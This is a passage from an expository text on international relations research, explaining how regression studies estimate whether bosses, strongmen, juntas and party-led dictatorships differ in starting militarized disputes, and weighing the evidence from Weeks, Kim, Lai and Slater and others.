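Altman's conquest data avoid some of these problems because every case is an attempt to take territory, but they still do not show how much a ruler wants to expand. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the value of the land largely fails to explain these seizures since 1945. They think that seizures often stem from military officers' career ambitions, and that people more often seize territory to be seen doing so than for its value. A government with no larger plan of conquest may therefore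 make such an attempt.

A high rate of disputes is better evidence that a state is ready to use force in its existing quarrels than that it wants to rule other countries. A count of disputes also doesn't measure how much the state was trying to take, since a border alert and an invasion each count as one dispute.

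## Measuring how much regime type matters

A rate of disputes per opportunity still reflects a ruler's circumstances as well as the ruler. The Soviet Union had a dozen neighbours, a huge army and interests on every continent, so it would probably have got into more disputes than Paraguay under any form of government. To allow for such differences, researchers use regression, which estimates how strongly one thing is associated with another while holding other measured things constant.

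### From pairs and years to an odds ratio

The data form a table with one row for each directed dyad-year, which is a pair of states in a given year with the possible attacker listed first. The outcome column is 1 if the first state started a militarized dispute with the second that year and 0 if it didn't, so Iraq's row against Kuwait for 1990 has a 1. The other columns give the first state's regime type and the circumstances of the pair.

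Researchers then look for the formula that best fits the ones and zeros. They usually choose logistic regression, which works with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With Weeks's four types, the formula looks like this:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁·machine + b₂·junta + b₃·boss + b₄·strongman + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

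p is the probability that the first state starts a dispute with the second that year. ln is the natural logarithm, and its use here keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the other numbers are. Each regime term equals 1 if the first state has that type of regime and 0 if it doesn't. The x's are the other circumstances, which researchers call controls, and a sets the general level. Democracies have no term because the formula compares the four types with them. Dictatorships that fit none of the types go into a separate "other" group, which the formula leaves out for brevity.

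The usual controls are power, distance, alliances and trade. A strong state can threaten more countries and expects to win more often. Few states can fight across an ocean. States with the same allies tend to have fewer quarrels, and trading partners lose business if they fight. Researchers usually also control for how long ago two states last had a dispute, because those that clashed recently are more likely to clash again.

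Adding controls does not always improve an estimate. Suppose a strongman frightens off a neighbour's merchants and later attacks that neighbour. If we hold trade constant, we remove part of the effect of his rule, because he caused the collapse in trade. But if we leave trade out, we may blame him for hostility that kept the two countries from trading long before he took power. It's therefore worth comparing estimates with and without the full set of controls.

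We turn a coefficient into an odds ratio by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient. If the coefficient for juntas is 0.68, then e^0.68 ≈ 2.0, so a junta's odds of starting a dispute are about twice those of a democracy in the same measured circumstances. To compare two kinds of dictatorship, we subtract one coefficient from the other and raise e to the power of the difference.

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only if the event is rare. An odds ratio of 3 raises a probability of 0.1 per cent to almost 0.3 per cent, but it raises a probability of 25 per cent to 50 per cent, which is only twice as high.

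### Personal rule or military rule

Early studies of this kind disagreed about which dictatorships were dangerous. Peceny and Butler used Geddes's original types, including the hybrids, to study which dictatorships started disputes with which others. Party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes with many of the other types, and other dictatorships also started fewer disputes with them. Personalist regimes started more disputes and were targeted more often.

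If other dictatorships start more disputes with personalist regimes, some personalist rulers may simply have hostile neighbours, and a ruler who expects an attack has a reason to attack first. But the neighbours may also be reacting to the ruler, so we can't tell from this finding who made the relationship hostile.

Peceny and Butler explained the pattern with selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed. The theory holds that a leader's policies depend on how many supporters he needs to stay in office. A ruler who needs only a few can keep them loyal with money and jobs even after a failed war. A leader who needs many can't afford to pay them all off, so he has more reason to avoid failure.

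Lai and Slater (2006), in *Institutions of the Offensive*, studied disputes between 1950 and 1992 and found that military regimes were more likely than party regimes to start them, whether or not one man dominated the regime. They argued that scholars had paid too much attention to whether one man made the decisions, and that it mattered more whether a regime rested on a ruling party or on the army. A ruling party gives a dictator a way to control society and hold the elite together. Generals usually have nothing as effective, so they are less secure and more often turn to conflict abroad to fend off challenges at home.

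The studies disagree most about the civilian ruler whom nobody can check. Lai and Slater expected him to act as cautiously as a party leadership. Peceny and Butler used Geddes's personalist category, which includes both civilians and generals, so their results can't show whether one group or both accounted for the high rate.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers sorted the rulers. *Trigger-happy?* (Siverson and Johnson 2016) compares Weeks's coding with Lai and Slater's, leader by leader, for the years both cover. Weeks coded 105 leaders as heading juntas and Lai and Slater coded 50, but they agreed on only 16. They agreed much more often about which leaders headed a military government of any kind, where Weeks had 165, Lai and Slater had 185, and 121 were on both lists. Identifying a junta requires judging whether other soldiers could stop the man in charge, and the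 claim about unchecked rulers depends on that harder judgement.

### Weeks's estimates

For *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks analysed 901,540 directed dyad-years from 1946 to 1999. That is about 16,700 a year, or roughly every possible directed pair among 130 states. She therefore included many pairs with no realistic chance of fighting, and relied on the controls to account for that.

Her basic model compares each type of dictatorship with democracies. The coefficients are 0.17 for machines, 0.68 for juntas, 0.84 for bosses and 1.07 for strongmen. The table below gives these as odds ratios, along with odds ratios relative to machines from two more demanding models.

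| Type | Coefficient against democracies, basic model | Odds ratio against democracies, basic model | Odds ratio against machines, basic model | Odds ratio against machines, all controls | Odds ratio against machines, fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Junta | 0.68 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Boss | 0.84 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Strongman | 1.07 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

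The coefficient for machines is not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. Weeks concludes that civilian regimes with powerful elite audiences are no more belligerent overall than democracies. Her estimate is compatible with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. If the coefficient's margin of error were 0.3 either way, for example, machines' odds could be anywhere from 12 per cent below to 60 per cent above those of democracies.

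The gap between machines and the other dictatorships widens when Weeks adds all her controls. One likely reason is that the machines include the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, two great powers with long borders and many neighbours. A model with fewer controls would make machines look more aggressive than they were.

With all the controls included, the four types also let us separate personal rule from military rule. Personal rule matters much more among civilians, where a boss has three times the odds of a machine, than among soldiers, where a strongman's odds are only about a third higher than a junta's (3.6 / 2.7 ≈ 1.3). Likewise, military rule multiplies the odds by 2.7 if the leader's colleagues can check him but by only 1.2 if they can't.

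Machines are much more cautious than the other three types, which differ little from one another. If personal rule and military rule each multiplied the odds independently, strongmen would have about eight times the odds of machines (2.7 × 3.0 ≈ 8), but the estimate is less than half that. These results support Peceny and Butler's view that personal rule goes with conflict, though clearly only among civilian regimes. They also support Lai and Slater on juntas but contradict them on bosses, whom they expected to behave like machines.

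The size of the dataset makes these estimates look more certain than they are. Saddam's Iraq has a separate row for nearly every other state in every year of his rule, but all those rows reflect the decisions of one man. Siverson and Johnson count 299 leaders in Weeks's four types, so a few very active ones could shift the result for a whole type. Researchers can adjust their margins of error for repeated observations of the same pair of states, but that alone doesn't account for one ruler appearing in more than a hundred pairs.

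Weeks also applied her model to Iraq and Kuwait in 1990, changing only Iraq's regime type and keeping the pair's other measured circumstances the same. In the model, Iraq was more than twice as likely to start a dispute with Kuwait under a junta, boss or strongman as under a machine.

This calculation is easier to grasp than an odds ratio, but it predicts the chance of any militarized dispute, not the chance that a party leadership in Baghdad would have invaded and annexed Kuwait. It also doesn't describe how Saddam reached his decision, and it assumes that a machine in Iraq would have inherited the same situation. By 1990 Iraq had a large army and heavy debts, some of them to Kuwait, because Saddam had invaded Iran ten years earlier. A more cautious government might never have had that army or those debts.

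### Comparing each pair with itself

The controls cover only what someone has measured. Two neighbours may have a history of massacres, a disputed shrine or a river that both need, none of which is in the data. If such pairs also tend to have strongmen, the estimated effect of strongmen will include disputes that these other factors caused.

Fixed effects get around this. They replace the single level a with a separate level for each directed pair, which absorbs everything about that pair that stays the same. The estimated effect of regime type then comes only from changes over time within pairs. Suppose a country spent 20 years under a boss and started a dispute with its neighbour in four of them, then spent 20 years under a machine and started one in two of them. Its odds were 4/16 = 0.25 under the boss and 2/18 ≈ 0.11 under the machine, so this pair points to an odds ratio of about 2.25.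 The model combines evidence like this from all the pairs.

With fixed effects for each pair of countries, Weeks's odds ratios relative to machines fall to about 1.9 for juntas and 1.6 for both bosses and strongmen. This model omits controls that don't change within a pair, such as distance. Machines are still the most cautious type, but by a much smaller margin, and juntas are now the most belligerent. Kim, who also allowed for lasting differences between pairs, found civilian personalist regimes the most belligerent, so the order of the other three types isn't settled.

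Lasting differences between pairs probably account for some of the drop, but the sample also shrinks from 901,540 directed dyad-years to under 30,000, about 3 per cent of the original. The model drops every pair in which the first state never started a dispute with the second, because the best fit for such a pair is a zero probability of a dispute under every ruler. Losing a pair like Paraguay and Mongolia matters little. But the model also drops pairs in which the first state had a serious quarrel with a neighbour and never threatened it, and these are the strongest examples of the restraint that Weeks's theory is about.

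The remaining pairs help compare regime types only if the first state's regime changed type. Mexico had the same ruling party throughout these years, so its record can't show what a Mexican strongman would have done. The comparison therefore relies on countries that changed type, and those countries may be unusual. Regime changes often come with coups, purges or revolutions, any of which can affect relations with other states.

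Errors in dating a regime also matter more here, because the comparison may depend on just a few disputes. If a coder puts the end of one man's personal rule two years too late, an average over hundreds of thousands of rows barely changes. But if the country started a dispute in those two years, the error counts that dispute under the wrong regime type in every pair it belongs to. Random errors of this sort usually push an odds ratio towards 1.

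Fixed effects also can't remove causes that change over time. In February 1979 a revolution brought Ayatollah Khomeini to power in Iran, and that July Saddam became president of Iraq. Relations between the two countries got much worse. If we compared Iraq's behaviour towards Iran before and after 1979, we couldn't tell how much of the change came from the new ruler in Baghdad and how much from the new one in Tehran.

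The larger ratios are more useful for judging which of today's dictatorships are most likely to start a dispute, since a forecaster doesn't need to know whether the ruler or the region is responsible. The smaller ratios are closer to measuring the effect of a change within a country, such as China's move towards personal rule. But they come from an unusual set of countries, and miscoding may have made them too small. A fair estimate is that unchecked rulers have between one and a half and three and a half times a party leadership's odds of starting a dispute, although the true figure could lie outside that range.

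### From ratios to probabilities

An odds ratio doesn't tell us how often anything happens. To get a probability we need a baseline, and the one used here is an assumption made for illustration. Suppose that a machine has a 2 per cent chance each year of starting a dispute with a particular neighbour with which it is on bad terms. The odds are 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0204. With all controls, a strongman's odds are 3.6 times higher, or about 0.073, which is a probability of 6.8 per cent. If the chance is the same every year, the chance of at least one dispute in ten years is

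1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Type (illustrative baseline) | One year, all controls | Ten years, all controls | One year, fixed effects | Ten years, fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2.0% | 18% | 2.0% | 18% |
| Junta | 5.2% | 42% | 3.7% | 32% |
| Boss | 5.8% | 45% | 3.2% | 27% |
| Strongman | 6.8% | 51% | 3.2% | 27% |

Over ten years, the neighbour of a strongman would face about an even chance of a dispute on the larger estimate and about one in four on the smaller. The neighbour of a machine would face a chance of less than one in five. The calculation assumes that the regime keeps its type for ten years and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. In reality disputes cluster, so with the same yearly average, more decades have several disputes and more have none.

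The baseline risk of a dispute matters at least as much as the type of ruler. For two distant states with little to quarrel about, the yearly chance of one starting a dispute with the other might be 0.02 per cent under a machine. The ten-year chance would then be about 0.2 per cent under a machine and 0.7 per cent under a strongman, a difference of little practical importance. If a state had five hostile neighbours and a yearly chance of 2 per cent for each under a machine, its chance of starting at least one dispute in a year would be about 10 per cent, against 30 per cent under a strongman.

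The Correlates of War Project has recorded about one war for every 25 disputes. If disputes turned into wars at that rate under every kind of regime, the hostile neighbour in the table would face a ten-year risk of war of about 0.8 per cent from a machine and 2.7 per cent from a strongman. But the rate probably varies by regime. A ruler who is readier to start a dispute may also be readier to escalate it, which would make the gap in wars wider than the gap in disputes. If many of that ruler's disputes are empty threats, the gap in wars would be narrower.

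### Tests with other data

Later researchers have checked the pattern using other outcomes and newer data, with mixed results. Siverson and Johnson studied leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999 and measured how many days passed before each leader's first dispute. In their data, 509 leaders started at least one dispute, and 329 started one that involved the use of force.

Strongmen were the quickest for both kinds of dispute, under both Weeks's coding and Lai and Slater's. Leaders of juntas were also quicker than average under Weeks's coding, but not significantly so under Lai and Slater's. Bosses and machines were not significantly quicker than other states.

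This is good evidence about strongmen, since the result held when the researchers changed how they sorted the rulers. It doesn't support the idea that civilian bosses are dangerous, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because few rulers are unchecked when they take office. Stalin needed several years to defeat his rivals, and a boss who spent his first years doing the same might start many disputes later even if he was slow to start his first.

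*Checks and Balances*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict, combines Weeks's regime codes with the corrected dispute data from Gibler and his colleagues to calculate how often each type of country started a dispute. Bosses and strongmen had the highest rates, juntas and machines were in between, and democracies and the unclassified states had the lowest. So the basic ranking doesn't depend on the errors that the corrections removed.

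The author then added an estimate of how willing each leader was to use force, to see which regimes kept hawkish leaders in check. The chance of a dispute rose significantly with the leader's willingness to use force in machines and boss regimes, but hardly changed with it in democracies, juntas and strongman regimes. The author took this to mean that machines were bad at restraining their leaders, the opposite of what Weeks argued.

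That reading is doubtful. Nearly all strongmen and heads of juntas score high on willingness to use force, so there are few mild ones for comparison. If a strongman regime starts many disputes whoever leads it, the effect of the leader's attitude will look small even though nobody is restraining him. The model also analyzes single countries instead of pairs of countries and leaves out power and distance, so it can't account for the reach of the Soviet Union and China. The author accepts that a model of pairs with more controls might give a different answer. Still, the result for machines suggests that a party leadership doesn't always hold back a leader who wants to use force.

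Newer data on pairs of regimes make party regimes look more peaceful. Perry's doctoral dissertation, *Credible Autocracies* (2021), found that conflict between two regimes dominated by ruling parties was about as frequent as conflict between two democracies. But many of the communist party regimes were allies, and the finding doesn't show how party regimes treat other kinds of regimes.

The clearest contrary result comes from Ishiyama and colleagues, who studied which states were the first to use violent force between 1980 and 2002. They found little support for the claim that dictatorships with more checks on the executive were less likely to do so. Because they excluded mere threats and displays of force, their result is a better guide to serious aggression than a count of all disputes. It would matter less if their measure of checks were mainly about parliaments, which are a poor guide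 to the checks on leaders in party dictatorships. But if the measure reflects who can stop a leader, the difference between checked and unchecked dictators may be smaller for violent attacks than for disputes in general.

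## Testing whether regime type is the cause

Fixed effects don't control for causes that change over time. A worsening border quarrel, a revolution, or a war that changes who controls the army might lead both to unchecked rulers and to disputes.

### Territorial rivals

Kim tested the rival explanation that territorial disputes lead to both military rule and armed conflict. A state that expects a neighbour to seize its land builds a large army and gives its generals money and control over appointments and planning, which also gives them the means to overthrow the government. Civilian rulers could protect themselves by promoting officers for loyalty or splitting the army into competing forces, but both measures would weaken the army against the neighbour. The dispute also causes armed clashes, whoever is in charge. Juntas might have a worse record than party regimes, then, because officers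 tend to take power in countries that already have a dangerous border.

Pakistan fits this account. It first fought India over Kashmir in 1947, eleven years before its army took power, and fought India again in 1965 under a general, Ayub Khan. The dispute with India had helped make the army so powerful, so blaming the 1965 war on military rule requires accounting for that dispute.

Kim first examined where juntas emerge, using two lists of rival states. The first counts two states as rivals if they have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. The second uses leaders' statements and historical accounts to identify governments that saw each other as threatening enemies. Juntas were about three times as likely to emerge in a country with a territorial rival as in a country with no rivals when using the first list, and about twice as likely when using the second. Rivals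 over other issues made no significant difference. Territorial rivals had no systematic link with the other kinds of dictatorship, so they explain less about where personalist rulers come from.

Kim then estimated which regimes start disputes, using 849,862 directed dyad-years from 1946 to 2000. Three of his estimates use random effects, which give each directed pair its own baseline tendency to have disputes, as fixed effects do, but assume that these baselines follow a bell curve. This method keeps pairs that never had a dispute in the sample, but it assumes that a pair's baseline is unrelated to its regime type, which is part of what is in doubt. He also ran fixed effects and got similar results.

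The table converts his coefficients into odds ratios relative to machines.

| What the estimate allows for | Junta | Strongman | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, distance, alliances and trade | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus territorial rivals | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| The same, plus rivals of every kind | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Random effects, without rivals | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Random effects, plus territorial rivals | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
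| Random effects, plus rivals of every kind | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

If there were no real difference between juntas and machines, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row only about 2 per cent of the time. Controlling for territorial rivals raises that figure to 19 per cent. Kim concludes that the link between military rule and conflict disappears. This is slightly too strong for these two estimates, because the difference between the two coefficients falls by only about 40 per cent. The gap does vanish when he adds rivals of every kind or uses random effects.

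Controlling for every kind of rival is a harsh test, because one of the lists defines rivals by their disputes. Being on that list multiplies the odds of a new dispute by about 49. If a strongman picks three fights with a neighbour, he creates a rivalry, and an estimate that holds the rivalry constant no longer attributes later fights to his regime. Kim partly accepts this objection, since he treats territorial rivalries as given but acknowledges that generals may start them to strengthen their own position. In the random-effects estimate without rivals, which avoids this problem, juntas are still no more belligerent than machines.

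A reviewer of Kim's article suggested a different common cause. In some countries little restrains the use of violence, which may make it easier for soldiers to take power and make governments less likely to settle their borders peacefully. To check this, Kim separated disputes over territory from all others. Juntas and strongmen started more territorial disputes than machines did, but not more disputes of other kinds. If a general readiness to use violence explained the difference, they should have started more of both. The same result counts against Weeks's argument that officers' training makes them see force as a normal tool of policy, because that should also lead them to start more disputes that aren't about territory.

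### Bosses and strongmen

The evidence against juntas is therefore weak, but the evidence against civilian bosses is much stronger. Bosses' odds of starting a dispute are about twice those of machines in five of the six estimates, and 1.7 times in the other. This comparison is the most direct test of the claim about unchecked rulers, because both regimes are civilian and differ mainly in whether anyone can stop the leader. The ratio is also about two when Kim defines the aggressor as the state that wanted to change the status quo, instead of the state that acted first.

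The evidence on strongmen is mixed. Their odds are about 1.4 times those of machines after he allows for territorial rivals, and no higher than machines' after he allows for all rivals. But Weeks ranked strongmen as the most belligerent type in most of her estimates, and Siverson and Johnson found them the quickest to start a dispute.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from how Kim sorted the regimes. He put countries that mixed party, military and personal rule into his junta group, including Egypt from 1953 and Paraguay from 1955, while Weeks codes Egypt's Nasser as a strongman. His machine group follows the party labels of Geddes and colleagues, so it includes the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao, two of the century's most powerful personal rulers. Including them probably makes machines look more aggressive and lowers every ratio in the table. But the sorting doesn't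 explain the whole disagreement, because in one of his many checks Kim combined Weeks's measure of personal power with the uniform rule, and military dictatorships still didn't start more disputes than civilian ones.

A separate analysis by Kim also weakens the evidence that bosses start more disputes than machines. It counted all the disputes a country started in a year, without splitting them by target. Bosses started only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many disputes as machines, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be zero. Weeks, replying to a similar suggestion, defended analyzing pairs of states because the strongest known predictors of conflict, such as distance and trade, describe pairs. That is a good reason to trust the larger estimate from pairs more. But if bosses really had twice the odds of starting a dispute with each possible target, their totals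 should show the difference too.

Kim also found that bosses stood out only in disputes that were not over territory. A ruler who often quarrels with his neighbours about refugees or airspace isn't necessarily more willing to take their land. But the non-territorial disputes include attempts to overthrow or dictate to another government, which count as expansion, so Kim's two categories can't show whether bosses expand more.

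Monarchies started the fewest disputes. Kim estimates that a boss is about three times as likely to start one as a democracy and six times as likely as a monarchy. This fits poorly with Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans's argument that kings and generals fight more than civilian dictators because they are more likely to face death or prison after losing power. Kim suggests that royal families may share power through councils, which would make a king more like a constrained party leader.

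His estimates also cast some doubt on Weeks's conclusion that machines are as peaceful as democracies. Once he allows for territorial rivals, the odds for machines are about a third higher than for democracies, a statistically significant difference. With random effects, they are 50 to 60 per cent higher. Including Stalin and Mao may explain some of this, but party leaderships look less restrained than they do in Weeks's data.

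### Revolutions

Revolutions might produce both unchecked rulers and wars, and neither Weeks's fixed effects nor Kim's controls account for them. Scholars agree that countries are especially likely to get into military conflicts soon after a revolution. Revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power, and they often end with one man in control. If the leaders' aggression is the whole explanation, personal rule may have no effect of its own on war.

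Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, separate the effect of regime type from the effect of revolution by comparing revolutions with one another. If revolution alone were responsible, the kind of government that followed wouldn't matter. They found that revolutions ending in a personalist dictatorship were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than revolutions ending in other forms of government. They argue that revolutions bring in leaders who want to change the status quo and tolerate high risks, and that personal rule then removes the people who could have restrained or replaced them.

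Libya fits this pattern. Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the monarchy in 1969 and concentrated power in his own hands. He fought a short border war with Egypt in 1977 and repeatedly sent troops into Chad. The finding is about how likely conflict is, so it allows for exceptions such as North Vietnam, whose revolution produced a party leadership that spent much of the next three decades at war.

The comparison also cannot rule out that a leader's character explains both his personal rule and his aggression. A man determined to dominate neighbouring countries may be equally determined to dominate his comrades, so revolutions that ended in personal rule may have had the most aggressive leaders from the start. One way to test this is to follow the same leader over time, using yearly scores of personal power, and see whether he starts more disputes after he escapes his colleagues' control. Mao would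 be a useful case, because his colleagues could partly restrain him in 1962 but not in 1967.

The result also applies less directly to today's largest dictatorships. Putin and Xi both rose through existing institutions and then weakened the limits on their power. Colgan and Weeks show that personal rule is dangerous after a revolution, when the new leader often has ambitions that his predecessor lacked. That leaves open whether it is as dangerous when an established official gradually takes control.

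### Conflict that creates unchecked rulers

Causation may also run the other way, from conflict to personal rule. A leader at war can jail his rivals as traitors, set up new security forces and put loyal men in command. Egypt in 1967 may be an example. Downes argued in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues that Nasser gained control of his army only after the defeat, by purging his rivals in the military.

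*The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026), an article in the journal *Conflict Management and Peace Science*, makes a related argument. It argues that the outbreak of civil conflict is a temporary shock that changes what a country's elites want and can do, which gives the dictator an opportunity to gather power. For example, officers who fear the rebels more than they fear him may let him take over appointments that they would normally defend.

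The article is about civil conflict, so it doesn't show that wars between states strengthen dictators in the same way. But civil wars often cross borders, for instance when a neighbour shelters rebels and the army pursues them. One civil war could therefore both make a dictator more powerful and cause more disputes with neighbouring countries. A researcher who ignored the civil war would attribute those disputes to the dictator's power.

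Researchers usually protect against reverse causation by using the regime type from the year before the dispute, as Kim does, so that the dispute can't affect the label used to explain it. But this doesn't help much with long rivalries. If a leader tightens his grip after every clash with the same neighbour, last year's regime type already reflects the earlier clashes. Using one label for a regime's whole life makes this worse, because a ruler who won control through a war can count as unchecked in the years before the war.

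Alex Weisiger, another reviewer in the roundtable, thought it nearly impossible to rule out reverse causation completely, but he found Weeks's defence against it reasonable. Some well-known cases support her. Stalin had destroyed his rivals before he attacked Finland in 1939, and Saddam had purged his party's leadership a year before he invaded Iran. Reverse causation could still explain part of the average gap, especially among less famous rulers, because it is harder to date when they consolidated power.

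### Leaders who are readier to fight

The difference may also come from the leaders rather than their regimes. Kim cites a study by Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam of more than 2,500 leaders between 1875 and 2004, which found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts. If leaders' histories affect what they do, researchers need to ask how a regime changes the behaviour of leaders who are equally ready to fight.

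*Checks and Balances* tries to test whether regime type is the cause. It found that a leader's willingness to use force made more difference in machines and boss regimes than in the other types. It suggests this may be because civilian dictatorships are better at rallying public support for a hawkish policy, while generals fear losing control at home if they fight abroad.

The chapter improves on most studies of pairs because its margins of error allow for the same leader appearing in many rows of data. But its model leaves out power and geography, so its results could easily mislead when applied to machines. The model estimates a leader's willingness to use force largely from his biography, including military service. Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping had both been political officers in wartime, and they later led huge countries with many neighbours. Julius Nyerere had been a schoolteacher, and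 he led Tanzania, a much smaller country. The model may attribute the difference between their countries' records to the men's attitudes, when much of it comes from the size and position of the countries.

A real link between the leader's attitude and his country's disputes also wouldn't prove that the party had failed to restrain him. Senior party officials choose the leader, and if they want a tougher foreign policy, they may pick a tougher man. The disputes that follow would then reflect what the whole leadership wanted. This is consistent with Weeks's theory, in which colleagues restrain a leader from wars they expect to go badly, not from every use of force.

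Weeks, by contrast, controls for many features of each pair of states but doesn't measure how willing each leader was to use force. The best test would add a measure of that willingness to a model of directed pairs with Weeks's controls, then compare bosses and machines whose leaders had similar scores. Until someone runs that test, *Checks and Balances*, a teaching text, isn't strong enough evidence to overturn Weeks's estimates.

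### Communist parties

Weisiger found that communist regimes made up 387 of the 627 machine country-years in Weeks's data, or about 62 per cent. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, he suggested that communist ideology might explain why machines were cautious. Marxist-Leninists believed that capitalism was doomed, and a leader who expects to win in the end has little reason to risk a major war now. If Weisiger is right, a party dictatorship with a different ideology might not be as cautious.

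In a preliminary check, however, Weisiger found that the peacefulness of machines came mainly from the non-communist ones, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, Kenya and Tanzania after independence, and Malaysia under Mahathir Mohamad. He warned that the effects of communism and regime type were hard to separate because the two overlap so much. Weeks agreed that later research should test more such alternative explanations.

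The check supports Weeks's theory, since ideology doesn't seem to be driving her result. But it raises a different problem, because these countries had limited means or limited reasons to fight. Mexico, for example, could not have hoped to beat its most important neighbour, the United States.

The machines that showed less restraint included the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, communist states with far more power than Kenya or Malaysia. If the evidence for restraint comes mostly from small or weak states, it is a poorer guide to how a party leadership behaves when it has the means to expand. A full test would compare communist and non-communist machines of similar power, but there are very few powerful non-communist ones. It would also have to allow for Moscow's control over much of Eastern Europe. Hungary's leaders after 1956 could hardly have threatened a neighbour without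 Soviet permission, so their calm is little evidence that their own party restrained them.

### How the target responds

In his review for the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Hein Goemans objected that Weeks's theory covers only one side of a conflict. He noted that she sets aside how states react to each other, although whether a quarrel becomes a war depends on what the target is willing to concede.

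Economists and political scientists often analyse disputes between states as bargains. Suppose that two states claim a piece of land worth 100 to each of them. The stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it should accept any deal that gives it more than 50. The weaker state can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so it should accept any deal that leaves it more than 30, which means the stronger state gets less than 70. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war, and the set of such settlements is called the bargaining range.

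Weeks replied that her theory fits this model. If the stronger state's ruler bears none of the costs of fighting, he will accept no less than 60, and the range of deals that both sides prefer to war shrinks to between 60 and 70. Secrecy or distrust can more easily prevent a settlement when the range is smaller. Her reply explains why an unchecked ruler's disputes could be more dangerous, but both sides would still prefer some deals to war. Her theory doesn't explain why the two governments fail to agree on one, and she left that question to future research.

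The target's reaction can also distort the count of disputes. A neighbour that expects a strongman to attack may give way before he makes any threat, so no dispute enters the data. A neighbour that expects a party leadership to back down may refuse its demands, and the leadership may then move troops to show that it is serious. Both reactions would make the gap between the regimes look smaller than it is. But neighbours may also arm against a strongman because they distrust him, and his response would then add to his total of disputes. Weeks's tests give the average result of all these reactions but do not show how much each one contributes.

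Goemans also objected that a regime's type usually stays the same for years, so it can't explain why a country went to war in 1938 and not in 1933. Some other change must explain the timing, such as a fall in export earnings or a rival's rearmament. He argued that to attribute a war to the regime, Weeks would have to show that another type of regime in the same situation would have stayed at peace. He added that a different type of regime might never have got into that situation.

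This is a fair criticism of using regime type to explain a particular war. It weakens the claim about averages less, since a type of regime can raise the risk of conflict every year without determining when a conflict starts. The more serious problem for comparing averages is that some regimes may create their own crises. Weeks accepted that later work should include factors that change within a regime's lifetime.

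### Which findings survive

The table compares the main findings under the three tests that have estimates and lists the main remaining doubt about each. Weeks's figures come from her fixed-effects models, and Kim's come mostly from his random-effects models.

| Finding | Allowing for rivals | Allowing for lasting differences between pairs | Counting each country's total disputes | Main remaining doubt |
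|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosses start more disputes than machines | Holds, at 1.7 to 2 times the odds | Holds, at 1.6 times (Weeks) or about 2.1 times (Kim) | Weaker, at 1.3 to 1.5 times the number | The leader's own character |
| Strongmen start more disputes than machines | Weakens with territorial rivals and vanishes with all rivals | Holds for Weeks, at 1.6 times, but not for Kim | No clear difference | How to sort mixed regimes |
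| Juntas start more disputes than machines | Weakens with territorial rivals and vanishes with all rivals | Holds for Weeks, at 1.9 times, but not for Kim | No clear difference | How to sort mixed regimes |
| Machines start no more disputes than democracies | Fails, at about 1.3 times the odds | Fails, at 1.5 to 1.6 times (Kim) | No clear difference | Whether powerful party regimes behave like weak ones |
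| Monarchies start the fewest disputes | Holds | Holds | Holds | The reason for it |

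## Comparing dictatorships with democracies, pair by pair

The estimates so far average a state's behaviour over every state it could have attacked. A government may, however, treat one kind of state very differently from another. Britain sent warships against both democratic Iceland and Argentina's military junta, but only the dispute with Argentina became a war. To study such differences, researchers classify the governments of both states in a pair and examine which combinations lead to conflict.

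### Two claims about democracies

Maoz and Russett's *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986* (1993) reported that democracies were in general about as prone to conflict and war as other states, but had rarely clashed violently with one another. If both findings are true, democracies must be unusually prone to conflict with dictatorships. Suppose a world has 51 democracies and 100 dictatorships, and each dictatorship has a 0.4 per cent chance a year of starting a dispute with any given state. Each dictatorship then starts an average of 0.6 disputes a year with the 150 other states. If the chance between two democracies is only 0.1 per cent, a democracy starts an average of 0.05 disputes a year with the other 50 democracies. To reach the same total of 0.6, it would have to start 0.55 a year with the 100 dictatorships. That is a 0.55 per cent chance for each, compared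 with 0.4 per cent for a dictatorship.

There is strong evidence that democracies keep the peace with each other. John Oneal and Bruce Russett repeatedly found that pairs of democracies had fewer disputes than other pairs of states, holding distance, power and alliances constant. They focused on the less democratic state in each pair, since one state is enough to start a dispute.

*Dictatorial Peace?* (Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry, 2002) models disputes between states from 1945 to 1994, using 376,728 pair-years (one pair of states in one year). According to its coefficients, as reprinted in *Reconsideration for the Ideological Cause of Peace among Single Party Regimes* (Li, 2011), two democracies had about 0.31 times the odds of a dispute that two states of different regime types had. Being neighbours multiplied the odds by about 19, and having a great power in the pair multiplied them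 by about 10. Geography and power therefore matter much more than regime type to whether two states have a dispute.

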